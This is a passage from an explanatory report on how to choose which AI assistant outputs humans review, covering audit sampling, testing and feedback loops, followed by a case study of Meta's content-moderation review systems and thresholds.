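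Suppose the insurer replaces 200 of its weekly coverage checks with planted errors. The share of wrong answers in the category queue rises from 4.5% to about 9%. Reviewing the planted errors takes time that would have averted 140 units of harm, but raising the catch rate on real errors from 70% to 71% would make up for that. The insurer can also use the planted errors to estimate the catch rate each week to within about 6 percentage points. They have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and keep missing the real ones. The insurer must also keep them from reaching customers.

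Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's is a more direct remedy for automation bias. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted the tendency to settle on the first suggestion. But judging first may not be enough. The pathologists had made their own estimates in an earlier session, and the AI's figure still influenced their final answers almost as much as those estimates did. The long gap between the two sessions may have weakened the effect of judging first.

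An independent judgement also takes longer. If it doubled the review time for each medication answer to twelve minutes, the insurer would have to give up all its coverage checks. That would be worthwhile only if the catch rate for medication rose from 70% to at least 79%. To save time, the pharmacist could write down only the correct dose before opening the assistant's answer.

The case for rotating reviewers between tasks is weaker. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watching a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand missed more of them after the first half-hour. That result and the decline among Anthropic's testers are reasons to keep sessions short, but neither shows that switching to another kind of review restores attention. A limit on the number of items would also transfer poorly between kinds of review. At six minutes each, 50 medication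 answers take five hours, while a programmer may get through 50 permission requests much faster.

Telling reviewers why an output was sent to them may not help them catch errors, since experiments with explanations have had mixed results. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists different amounts of explanation for an AI's suggestions and, in a second study, encouraged different attitudes towards AI. Neither did much to stop the radiologists following wrong suggestions. The EU AI Act expects overseers to be aware of automation bias, but warning reviewers about it may therefore achieve little alone.

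Reviewers seem to catch more errors when the information they get is more specific. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays several times, with AI results that were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The wrong results led the radiologists to make more mistakes, but they made fewer of these mistakes when the AI outlined the area it had marked as suspicious. With so few readers, the result is only suggestive. For an agent's actions, the equivalent would be to list the files a command will delete instead of showing only the command.

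The insurer could tell pharmacists that about 4% of medication answers are wrong and which kinds of mistake are most harmful. It should probably not show them the assistant's confidence, since they might stop looking for mistakes when it is high.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests the simpler change of making answers easy to reject. If pharmacists have to write a replacement for every answer they reject, they can clear the queue fastest by approving doubtful ones. The insurer could let them withhold an answer with one click and leave the rewriting to a colleague.

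## Testing the policy before and after launch

The insurer's policy now has a list of categories, a rule for each, a number of reviewers and an assumed catch rate. All of these come from past answers, so the insurer should test the whole policy on other answers before launch. It also has to keep measuring after launch, because the policy affects which errors anyone sees.

### Choosing the rule on some cases and testing it on others

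A rule usually does better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, because its designer picked what happened to suit those cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore split their 750 clinical audits randomly into two halves. They chose each agent's confidence threshold on one half and applied it unchanged to the other. A policy passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability on the second half reached the target.

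When thresholds were chosen to only just meet the target on the first half, 46% of the policies passed. When the thresholds had to beat the target by five percentage points, 95% passed. Policies need some margin because, with 375 cases, the lower end of the interval was typically about three points below the measured reliability, so a policy whose measured reliability only equals the target will fail.

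GLM-5.2 failed at a target of 76% even with the five-point margin. Its measured reliability was 76.2%, but the lower end of the interval was 72.5%, below the target. It would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised the share of verdicts under review from 10.9% to 32.0%.

All these results assume that reviewers resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still pass. At the 76% target, this was 66.1% for GPT-5.5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. If reviewers resolved only 80% of cases correctly, three of the 15 policies that passed would fail. At 75%, ten would fail. The insurer can measure its own reviewers' accuracy, rather than assume it, by having them work through the escalated answers in the test.

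The insurer should divide its test data by customer, so that answers from one conversation don't appear in both halves. It could also take the second half from later weeks, to see whether the rule still works after ordinary changes in what people ask. If the rule fails, the insurer can revise it but needs new answers for the next test, because reusing the second half would mean fitting the rule to that half as well.

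### What to measure in each category

The most important measure after launch is harm released, the harm from errors that reach customers because nobody checked the answer or the reviewer missed the error. The table gives the expected weekly figures when the insurer reviews all medication answers and 2,000 randomly chosen coverage answers.

| Category | Harm released | Errors found per 100 reviews |
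|---|---|---|
| Medication | 4,800 | 2.8 |
| Insurance coverage | 6,600 | 3.5 |
| Billing | 2,000 | No reviews |
| Opening hours and forms | 350 | No reviews |

Released coverage answers now cause more harm than released medication answers, although their context risk is much lower. To estimate these figures from real data, auditors have to sample both the answers that reviewers approved and the answers nobody read.

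The number of errors found per review is easy to record but ambiguous. A fall from 2.8 to 1.4 per 100 for medication could mean that the assistant now makes half as many mistakes, in which case harm released has fallen to 2,400 units a week, or that reviewers now catch only 35% of errors, in which case it has risen to 10,400. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch can show which has happened.

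The insurer should measure waiting time separately for each category, including the wait for the slowest tenth of answers, because an average can hide a few very long delays. It should also track overturned reviews, which are decisions that a second reviewer or an appeal reverses, and count wrongly approved answers separately from right answers that a reviewer changed. Customers rarely appeal against a mistake they haven't noticed, so a second reviewer should also recheck a random sample of decisions.

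### Labels only for reviewed answers

Reviewers' decisions provide plenty of data on errors, but only for the answers the rule sent them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. A court can observe failures to return only among the defendants a judge releases. These defendants are not a random sample, so it is hard to evaluate a model that would have released different people.

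D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work with a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to be stricter than the loan officers, but there were no records for applicants whom the model would have approved and the officers refused, because they never received loans. Similarly, the insurer's review records can show whether to review less in a category that people already check, but not whether to start reviewing one that nobody checks.

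Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to check 1,000 random billing answers a week. Without labels, none or all of them could be wrong, so the checks could avert anywhere from 0 to 3,500 units of harm. If auditors then find 6 errors in a random 300, the exact confidence interval for the error rate is 0.7% to 4.3%, and the checks would avert between about 26 and 151 units. Checking the same number of coverage answers averts 700 units, so the insurer can leave billing answers unread.

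Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. It starts with the cases of the most lenient judge, which have the most known outcomes, and estimates how a model would have done by detaining more of those defendants. The insurer could do something similar if one team reviewed far more answers than another and the answers went to the teams at random. A random audit is simpler and also covers answers that neither team would have read.

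### Counts of errors and feedback loops

An insurer can mislead itself by sending reviewers wherever they found the most errors last week. For example, suppose reviewers find 4 errors per 100 reviews in each of two categories of equal size and severity. The insurer happens to start with 300 reviews in category A and 100 in category B, and each week it moves 50 reviews to the category where reviewers found more errors.

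| Week | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Errors found in A | Errors found in B | Errors per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 4 in both |
| 2 | 350 | 50 | 14 | 2 | 4 in both |
| 3 | 400 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 in A, unknown in B |

By the third week, category B looks free of errors because nobody is checking it. If the insurer had compared errors found per review, it would have seen from the start that the categories were equally risky.

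Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Each day, an officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far. Any crime the officer discovers adds to that area's count. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to each is random, with odds that depend only on the starting counts. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually go only to the second.

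They also simulated two areas of Oakland using estimates of drug use. The estimates justified sending 56.7% of police to the first area, but the model eventually sent all of them there. The distortion shrank but did not disappear when they added crimes reported by residents.

The proposed remedy is to give each discovery less weight the more often police visit the area. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, the program discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those from the other area. In the simulations, this brought the shares close to the true ones.

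Ensign and colleagues wanted police numbers to be proportional to crime. The insurer has a different aim. If one category had a true error rate of 11% and another had 10%, with equal severity, the insurer would be right to use its next review on the first. But it would still need to keep auditing a sample of the second.

### How audit samples repair the estimates

Error rates among reviewed answers are comparable only if the insurer chose the answers in the same way. Suppose reviewers check the lowest-scored 2,000 of the 8,000 coverage answers and find 240 errors. Auditors also check a random 150 of the other 6,000 and find 4. Assuming nobody missed an error, the raw error rate is 244 out of 2,150, or 11.3%. Each audited answer represents 40 of the 6,000, so those 6,000 contain an estimated 160 errors. That brings the estimated total to 400 errors in 8,000 answers, or 5%.

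Ensign and colleagues' remedy applies the same principle, Horvitz–Thompson estimation, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection. The weights also make the estimate sensitive to luck. One more error among the 150 audits would raise the estimated rate for the whole category by half a percentage point.

Random audits made it possible to study errors that an AI system would miss in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs. Each month, state auditors intensively investigate a random sample of cases, including by interviewing the recipients again. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used the audit records to simulate three ways of choosing what staff should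 check before paying a benefit.

One method ranks cases with a risk model that uses features such as household size and income, much like a very detailed category rule. Another uses an AI system to flag specific discrepancies in the documents. A combined method checks the flags first, then gives unflagged cases an ordinary review in order of risk. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the threshold, the AI flags alone brought 19 below it, the risk model 25 and the combined method 26.

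The flags fell short mainly because some errors don't appear in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags to check before the state reached the threshold. Ordinary review of unflagged cases found errors that didn't appear in the documents.

The simulation also suggests that starting with flags keeps costs down. In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods worked, the risk model typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method. However, Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while checking one part of an unflagged case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Nobody has yet measured how well an AI system flags SNAP errors. When Chohlas-Wood changed which types of error the system could detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions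 below the threshold, while the combined method always brought at least 25 below it.

The combined method never searches a flagged case for further errors. This was one reason the District of Columbia stayed above the threshold: it needed to remove about 57% of its payment errors by value and removed 55%. The insurer could make a similar mistake if its reviewers checked only the sentence a model had marked as doubtful.

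### Drift and new versions

Error rates can change because the assistant changes or because customers ask different questions. How soon the insurer notices depends on the category. If the medication error rate rises from 4% to 6%, reviewers will find about 84 errors a week instead of 56, a difference too large to be chance. If the error rate for opening hours doubles from 0.5% to 1% and auditors check 150 of those answers a week, they will find an average of 1.5 errors a week instead of 0.75. The insurer would need about three months of audits to have an 80% chance of noticing that change.

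Some warning signs appear sooner because they need no labels. The insurer can watch the volume of each category, the share of answers in the "unknown" category and the share below the confidence threshold. A sudden change in any of these is a reason for extra audits, though it doesn't show whether errors have increased.

A new model version can change how answers are routed even if it is as accurate as the old one. In Yorke's experiment, eight setups of GPT-4o were almost equally accurate at sorting parliamentary questions, but 24.3% of the questions received different topics from different setups. When Yorke ran one setup five times, only 5.4% of questions changed topic. Before switching versions, the insurer should therefore run both on the same questions and count how many answers would change category or queue.

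Agreement between the versions would not prove that they were right. For 191 questions, all eight setups agreed on a topic that differed from the one human coders had chosen. The insurer should also keep disputed answers in its test. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all the setups agreed, the default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though its labels had not changed.

Chatrath and colleagues group changes by how much of the test an organisation has to repeat. If only the reliability target or the cost of review changes, the organisation can recalculate the policy from saved results. If the definition of an error changes, it can rescore the saved outputs, provided they contain the necessary information. If the model, its tools or the mix of cases changes, it has to run the whole test again.

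The insurer could also give a new version to 5% of customers first. That would produce about 1,500 answers a week on billing, coverage and medication, few enough for people to check them all. The extra work would replace 1,300 ordinary coverage checks and increase harm to other customers by about 910 units a week, so the trial should be short.

### Comparing two rules by random assignment

Random assignment can separate the effect of a rule from other changes, which comparing this month's rule with last month's can't do. It also reduces the problem of missing labels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes assigning AI recommendations to cases at random while people continue to make every decision.

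D'Amour explains why such a trial can compare two ways of making decisions even though some outcomes remain unknown. Suppose a lender divides 2,000 applicants at random between two teams of reviewers, 1,000 to each. The first team approves 600 applicants, and 550 of those repay. The second approves 500, and 480 of those repay. Since both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay, the second team must have refused about 70 more of them. The lender can work this out without knowing how many good borrowers applied.

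The insurer could compare the category rule with the score rule in the same way. If each applies to half of the customers, the category rule should stop about 63 errors a week and the score rule about 86. Both halves contain roughly the same number of wrong answers, so the category rule lets about 23 more errors reach customers. But the errors it stops would have done 6,300 units of harm, compared with about 1,840 for those the score rule stops.

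Rules that treat the most severe category identically are harder to compare. Choosing coverage answers by score instead of at random should avert about 980 more units a week among half of the customers. Chance variation in medication errors alone typically changes the weekly difference by about 1,500 units, which would hide this gain. If the insurer compares only coverage answers, chance variation is about 220 units, and one week is probably enough.

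The insurer should assign each customer, rather than each answer, to a rule, because a customer whose answer is late may ask again. Each rule also needs its own reviewers. With a shared team, a rule that sends many answers to review would slow the other rule's queue. The reviewers would also see a mixture of both queues, so the trial couldn't show whether they miss more errors under one rule.

The MASAI trial of breast screening avoided the problem of missing labels by counting cancers that screening missed but doctors later diagnosed. Doctors found these cancers regardless of how many radiologists had read the mammogram. Gommers and colleagues also reported how serious the cancers were, with 75 invasive cases in the group with AI support and 89 in the group without. The insurer's closest equivalent would be to track complaints and medical claims in both groups, although many harmful answers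 would leave no such record.

A random control sample can be a simpler alternative to a full trial. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to identify possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new benefit claimants. According to the department's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff also decide a random sample of requests. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. This comparison shows that the model is useful, but not whether it does better than a rule based on the type of claim.

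### Who waits and who gets checked

A rule can reduce harm overall while making some groups wait longer or face more questions. Amsterdam tested for this when it developed a model to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigation could involve requests for bank statements or a home visit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the city's first model.

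| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the measure in the second row, and unfair to Dutch applicants on the measure in the third. The city chose to equalise the second-row measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

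Amsterdam first had investigators check the flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. After finding bias against people with a migration background, the city changed the weights of its training data, and most of that bias disappeared. But in a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. The model had completely replaced the old process, so the city had no current group for comparison. It shelved the project that November.

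An internal DWP assessment in February 2024 also found significant disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In a later assessment, non-UK nationals were still more likely to be referred, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department compared this with how often staff rejected the referred requests. That comparison is relevant to whether the referrals were justified, but it doesn't measure how delays affected people with valid requests. The fairness assessment for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* does list payment timeliness among the factors considered.

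Unlike a fraud investigation, review of the insurer's answers also protects the person who has to wait. Suppose 6% of Portuguese speakers' questions concern medication, compared with 2% for all customers. Their answers will wait for a pharmacist three times as often, but reviewers will also stop more errors that could harm them. The insurer should therefore compare groups within each category, on both waiting times and harm from errors that reach customers. If Portuguese speakers wait longer than others for the same kind of medication answer, perhaps because few pharmacists read Portuguese, the extra wait gives them no extra protection.

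Chohlas-Wood similarly recommends that states measure processing times and requests for documents, as well as payment errors. A reviewer who asks for another payslip may prevent a wrong payment but may also delay a correct one.

### When to return to fuller review

The insurer should decide before launch which signs will lead to more review, and name someone who must act on them.

| Sign | Response |
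|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt or tool | Limit it to a small share of customers until it passes the test on new cases |
| A category's measured context risk rises above the cutoff | Review a random share until the confidence interval settles the matter |
| A severe error in a category that nobody reviews | Review or withhold similar answers until the cause is known |
| A medication question filed under opening hours | Search the category for drug names and review the matches |
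| A sudden change in volume or in the share of low scores | Audit more answers in the affected categories |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Improve the conditions of review before adding to the queue |

It makes sense for the insurer to add review on weaker evidence than it would need to remove it. Leaving medication answers unchecked for a few weeks could put someone in hospital, which is worse than taking up some of the reviewers' time with unnecessary checks over the same period.

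An error-rate trigger would not work for questions about opening hours, because that category's context risk can never rise above the cutoff. The greater danger is that the category contains questions that belong elsewhere, so auditors should check whether the software put each question in the right category as well as whether the answer was right.

Fuller review may also be impossible in a large category. Checking every billing answer would take 20,000 reviews a week, five times what the insurer's staff can do. If a new version of the assistant starts making serious billing errors, the insurer will have to restore the old version or stop answering billing questions, so it should keep the old version ready.

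## What content moderation has shown

Social media companies have long had to choose which posts human reviewers check, and they have often chosen by context, such as who posted something, where, and how serious the suspected violation was. In moderation, the output is a decision to leave a post up or remove it, and either decision can be wrong. The companies' experience shows how category rules work in practice, but not whether they prevent more harm than score rules. Most of the figures come from the companies, which often changed policies, thresholds and staffing at the same time. None of these changes was a randomized experiment comparing the two kinds of rules.

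### Ordering the queue

In November 2020 Facebook told reporters that it had changed the order in which its moderators saw posts. Moderators had mostly reviewed reported posts in the order they arrived. Software would now sort the queue by how severe the suspected violation was, how fast the post was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules.

These factors resemble those in the value-of-review rule. The likelihood of a violation is *p*, while severity and spread together determine how much harm a missed violation would do. Suppose a post has a 90% chance of being spam, would do 1 unit of harm per thousand views, and will get another 10,000 views. Its expected harm is 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9 units. A possible threat with a 30% chance of breaking the rules, 20 units of harm per thousand views and 5,000 views to come has an expected harm of 0.3 × 20 × 5 = 30 units. Moderators should check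 the threat first, although it is much less likely to be a violation.

Only future views matter in this calculation, because a review cannot undo the harm from past ones. Facebook did not publish its formula or say how much harm the new order prevented. The three factors did not include the number of posts already waiting, which Lykouris and Weng's rule takes into account.

British regulation uses the same three factors. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has a code of practice on illegal content that took effect in March 2025 under the Online Safety Act. The code recommends that large services, and services with several kinds of risk, have a policy on which content to review first. In setting the policy, services should consider at least how widely the content is spreading, how severe it may be and how likely it is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger (an organisation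 with relevant expertise) reported it. The code also recommends that these services set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation.

Ofcom leaves the weights to each company, so two services could follow the code and put the same posts in different orders. A company may also comply with the Act in ways the code doesn't describe. The rules make context part of the decision but don't specify how much review a category should get.

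### Cross-check and its list of protected accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best-documented example of choosing posts for review based on who wrote them. Its cross-check system, which dates from 2013, gives some posts extra human review after software or a moderator decides they break the rules. The extra review is meant to prevent mistaken removals and does not catch violations that the first check missed.

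*The Wall Street Journal* described the system in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives most of the known details.

Cross-check originally relied on lists of accounts. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, in October 2021. The lists included politicians, news publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account.

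Meta later added a second route, open to posts by any user. A program called the cross-check ranker chooses posts using five factors: the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the probability that the first decision was wrong, the post's predicted reach and the sensitivity of the account. The ranker combines a per-item score with facts about context. The table compares the two routes as they worked in 2022.

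| | Protected list | Ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Who can benefit | Accounts that Meta has listed | Any account |
| Human review before removal | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| While the post waits | It usually stays visible | It usually stays visible |
| If nobody reviews it | It stays up | Meta applies the first decision after two to four days |
| Share of first decisions that reviewers overturned | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80%, later about 70% |

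A high overturn rate suggests that a route is finding mistaken removals. The ranker's rate was high and fairly stable, while the list's rate was sometimes so low that most of the posts it protected broke the rules. Even so, Meta's regional reviewers had to review posts from listed accounts first and checked the ranker's choices only if they had time left.

Meta could therefore remove posts by default if the ranker had selected them but nobody reviewed them in time. If 75% of these posts broke no rule, 75% of the removals would be wrong. The true share may be lower, since reviewers probably took the highest-ranked posts first. The Oversight Board still thought it very likely that Meta was removing many legitimate posts this way.

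### Extra reviews in one direction

A post from a listed account could receive up to five reviews, including the first. A regional team checked it, then a specialist team, and a difficult case could go on to policy and legal staff and finally to senior leaders. The process ended as soon as any reviewer decided the post broke no rule, so each extra review gave a violating post another chance to stay up.

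Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of violating posts, independently of the others. With two extra reviews, 19% of violating posts would stay up, and with four, 34%. The increase would be smaller if reviewers tended to misjudge the same posts. A majority vote avoids this bias. With three such reviewers, only 2.8% of violating posts would stay up. Meta uses majority votes in another of its systems, Dynamic Multi Review, which chooses how many reviews a post needs based on factors such as its views and potential for harm.

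The overturn rate can't show which decisions were right. If reviewers became more reluctant to act against powerful users, the rate would rise and cross-check would appear to be working better. Meta gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it measured whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta could have measured this by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions from each route without knowing who had written the posts.

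### The cost of delay

Meta aimed to complete the first extra review for listed accounts within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.

Meta told the Oversight Board that posts get most of their views while they are new. If the rate at which people view a post halves every day, the post gets 29% of its total views in the first 12 hours and 97% in the first five days, so removing it after five days prevents very little harm. Reviewing the post before release would have avoided this problem, but Meta had in effect chosen to release it first and review it later.

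The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. News reports cited by the Oversight Board said the video stayed online for more than a day and got 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The post was severe and had an enormous audience, so any working priority system should have put it near the front of the queue. Meta eventually removed the post but did not disable the account, the normal penalty.

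Whether to leave a post up while it waits for review depends on how often the first decision is wrong. If reviewers overturn 30% of first decisions, hiding the posts does less harm unless hiding a legitimate post is at least 2.3 times as bad as showing a violating one. If they overturn 90%, leaving the posts up is better even if showing a violating post is eight times as bad as hiding a legitimate one. So a single rule for the whole list can't be right for all posts, or even for the same accounts at different times.

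The Oversight Board recommended using overturn rates for particular violations or languages to decide how soon to act and what to do with posts in the meantime. Meta agreed to study the rates but refused to base current decisions on them, because this could create a presumption of guilt before review. That would be a good objection to using a category's error rate as the verdict on a post, but it is weaker when the rate only determines a temporary measure, since a person would still make the final decision. Meta was already removing some extremely severe content pending review.

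Meta also agreed to eliminate the list's backlog but refused to publish how many views violating posts received during the delay. Without that figure, outsiders cannot compare the harm from waiting with the benefit of preventing mistaken removals.

### Who benefited from cross-check

At the time of the Oversight Board's briefing, 42% of the posts reviewed through the list came from the United States or Canada. Those countries had 9% of Facebook's monthly users and 20% of the listed accounts. Average revenue per user there was about three times as high as in Europe and twelve times as high as in the Asia-Pacific region.

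These shares alone don't prove the allocation was wrong, since extra reviews of North American posts would have made sense if Meta had made far more mistakes about them or if those mistakes had done more harm. But Meta had not established which groups had the most content removed by mistake, so it could not justify the difference with measured error rates.

Meta's definition of severity helps explain the result. One of its highest severity labels meant a risk that a mistake would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. Businesses could qualify for the cross-check list by how much they spent or earned on Meta's apps, and a dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were on it. Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders, even though it cited them when explaining why cross-check existed. The Oversight Board concluded that the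 programme served business interests more directly than human rights.

Cross-check's severity labels encouraged protecting Meta from embarrassing mistakes, and the program may have done that. An insurer could repeat the error by ranking its categories by the cost of complaints. Customers who were harmed but didn't complain would then get less review than those who complained loudly. The insurer should therefore measure severity by the harm to the people affected and record business costs separately.

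### Lower thresholds after 7 October 2023

Context can also affect how readily software acts without human review. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which some of its classifiers acted on content from the region. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the threshold for suppressing "hostile speech" fell from 80% to 25% for the Palestinian market.

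This category rule changed what the software would do by itself, but it did not require a person to check the uncertain comments.

If the scores were calibrated, the thresholds imply a judgement about the two kinds of mistake. Let *F* be the harm of hiding a legitimate comment and *H* the harm of showing a hostile one. Software that minimises expected harm should hide a comment when its probability of being hostile exceeds

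*F* / (*F* + *H*).

At a threshold of 80%, hiding a legitimate comment counts as four times as bad as showing a hostile one. Lowering the threshold to 25% made it count as only a third as bad, a twelvefold change. At the new threshold, three in four of the comments that only just qualified to be hidden would be legitimate.

A company might defend such a change during a war, when hostile speech could contribute to violence, but the defense depends on reliable scores, and there was reason to doubt Meta's. An earlier audit that Meta commissioned found that its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta had also not been using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments, because it lacked enough data for the classifier to work properly, so Hebrew comments did not get the automated check that Arabic comments did.

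Meta could instead have sent the uncertain comments to human reviewers. Suppose 10,000 comments scored between 25% and 80%, and 40% of them were hostile. Automatic suppression would hide 4,000 hostile comments and 6,000 legitimate ones. Reviewers spending half a minute on each comment could check them all in about 83 hours. If Meta had too few Arabic-speaking reviewers, they could at least have checked the most-viewed comments first.

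Meta also lowered a separate classifier's thresholds for detecting violent and graphic content, in all languages, from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, from December 2023, concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video without human review for breaking the rule on graphic content. It also rejected the user's appeal without human review, because the classifier was highly confident that the post broke the rule.

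After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta reversed its decision and restored the video with a warning screen. The company could not determine whether the video showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited, but said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning because its purpose was to raise awareness. The classifier had judged the post largely by what the images showed, although the right decision depended on why someone had posted them.

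The lower threshold may have contributed to the removal, as the Oversight Board suggested, but given the high confidence reported at the appeal, the old threshold might not have saved the post. A rule that sends only low-confidence decisions to people would not have saved it either. A rule requiring human review of all appeals about graphic content from a war zone would have sent this appeal to a reviewer, who might still have upheld the removal because the written content rule made no exception for raising awareness.

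Human Rights Watch (2023) documented 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship on Instagram and Facebook, from more than 60 countries. Most involved speech in support of Palestine. The cases can show how moderation failed, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because, as the organization stated, they were not necessarily representative. In over 300 of them, users could not appeal because the appeal system malfunctioned. Appeals are therefore an unreliable substitute for auditing the software's decisions, especially during a crisis.

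To limit the harm from its emergency measures, Meta did not penalize accounts when software removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules. This made mistakes less severe but did not restore wrongly removed posts. On 11 December, more than two months after the attack, the thresholds had not returned to their earlier levels. A temporary category rule needs an end date, or at least a date by which someone must justify keeping it.

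### Putting severe violations first

In January 2025 Meta changed how it looks for violations on all its platforms. It would continue to use software to search for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. The severity of a violation therefore affected whether a post could reach a moderator.

In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that one or two in every ten content removals in December 2024, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, the company turned off some error-prone systems, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds and in some cases required several reviews before removal. It reported that by the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half from the previous quarter. *Integrity Reports,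 Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% since the effort began.

A platform can make fewer mistakes by judging posts more accurately or by removing fewer of them. If it removes 1,000 posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes. If it then removes only 500 at the same error rate, it makes 75. To reduce mistakes by 75%, it would also have to halve the error rate, to 7.5%. Meta reported fewer removals across many policy areas in early 2025, so its figures for mistakes combine greater accuracy with less enforcement.

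Meta later published precision, the share of removals that are correct. This is a better measure of accuracy but doesn't count the violations that a platform leaves up. Meta accounts for those by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. The table gives precision for both platforms and the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, where the trade-off was clearest.

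| Period | Precision | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 80% to 90%, a rough estimate | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| First quarter 2025 | Not reported | About 0.09% | More such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter 2025 | Not reported | Increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
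| Fourth quarter 2025 | Not reported | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

The third-quarter precision and the explanation for that quarter come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The prevalence figures for the second half of 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which also mentions a software bug that briefly more than doubled mistaken removals. The latest figures are in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

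The reported prevalence of violent content about tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. The January policy may not have caused all of that increase. Meta changed how reviewers labelled its samples in 2025 and began using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026, so the figures are not fully comparable. Wars and other events also affect how much violent content people share.

The report for the second quarter of 2025 is the most informative about cause, because Meta attributed the increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The increase is good evidence that relaxing enforcement caused some harm. The policy may still have been right, since a few more views of violent posts may do less harm than removing many legitimate posts. Meta did not publish the severity figures needed to compare the two.

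Meta reported that the prevalence of most other kinds of violation stayed roughly constant. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06%–0.07% of views to 0.07%–0.08%. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10%–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07%–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed this fall to using large language models to find content its other systems had missed.

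### When an average hides a category

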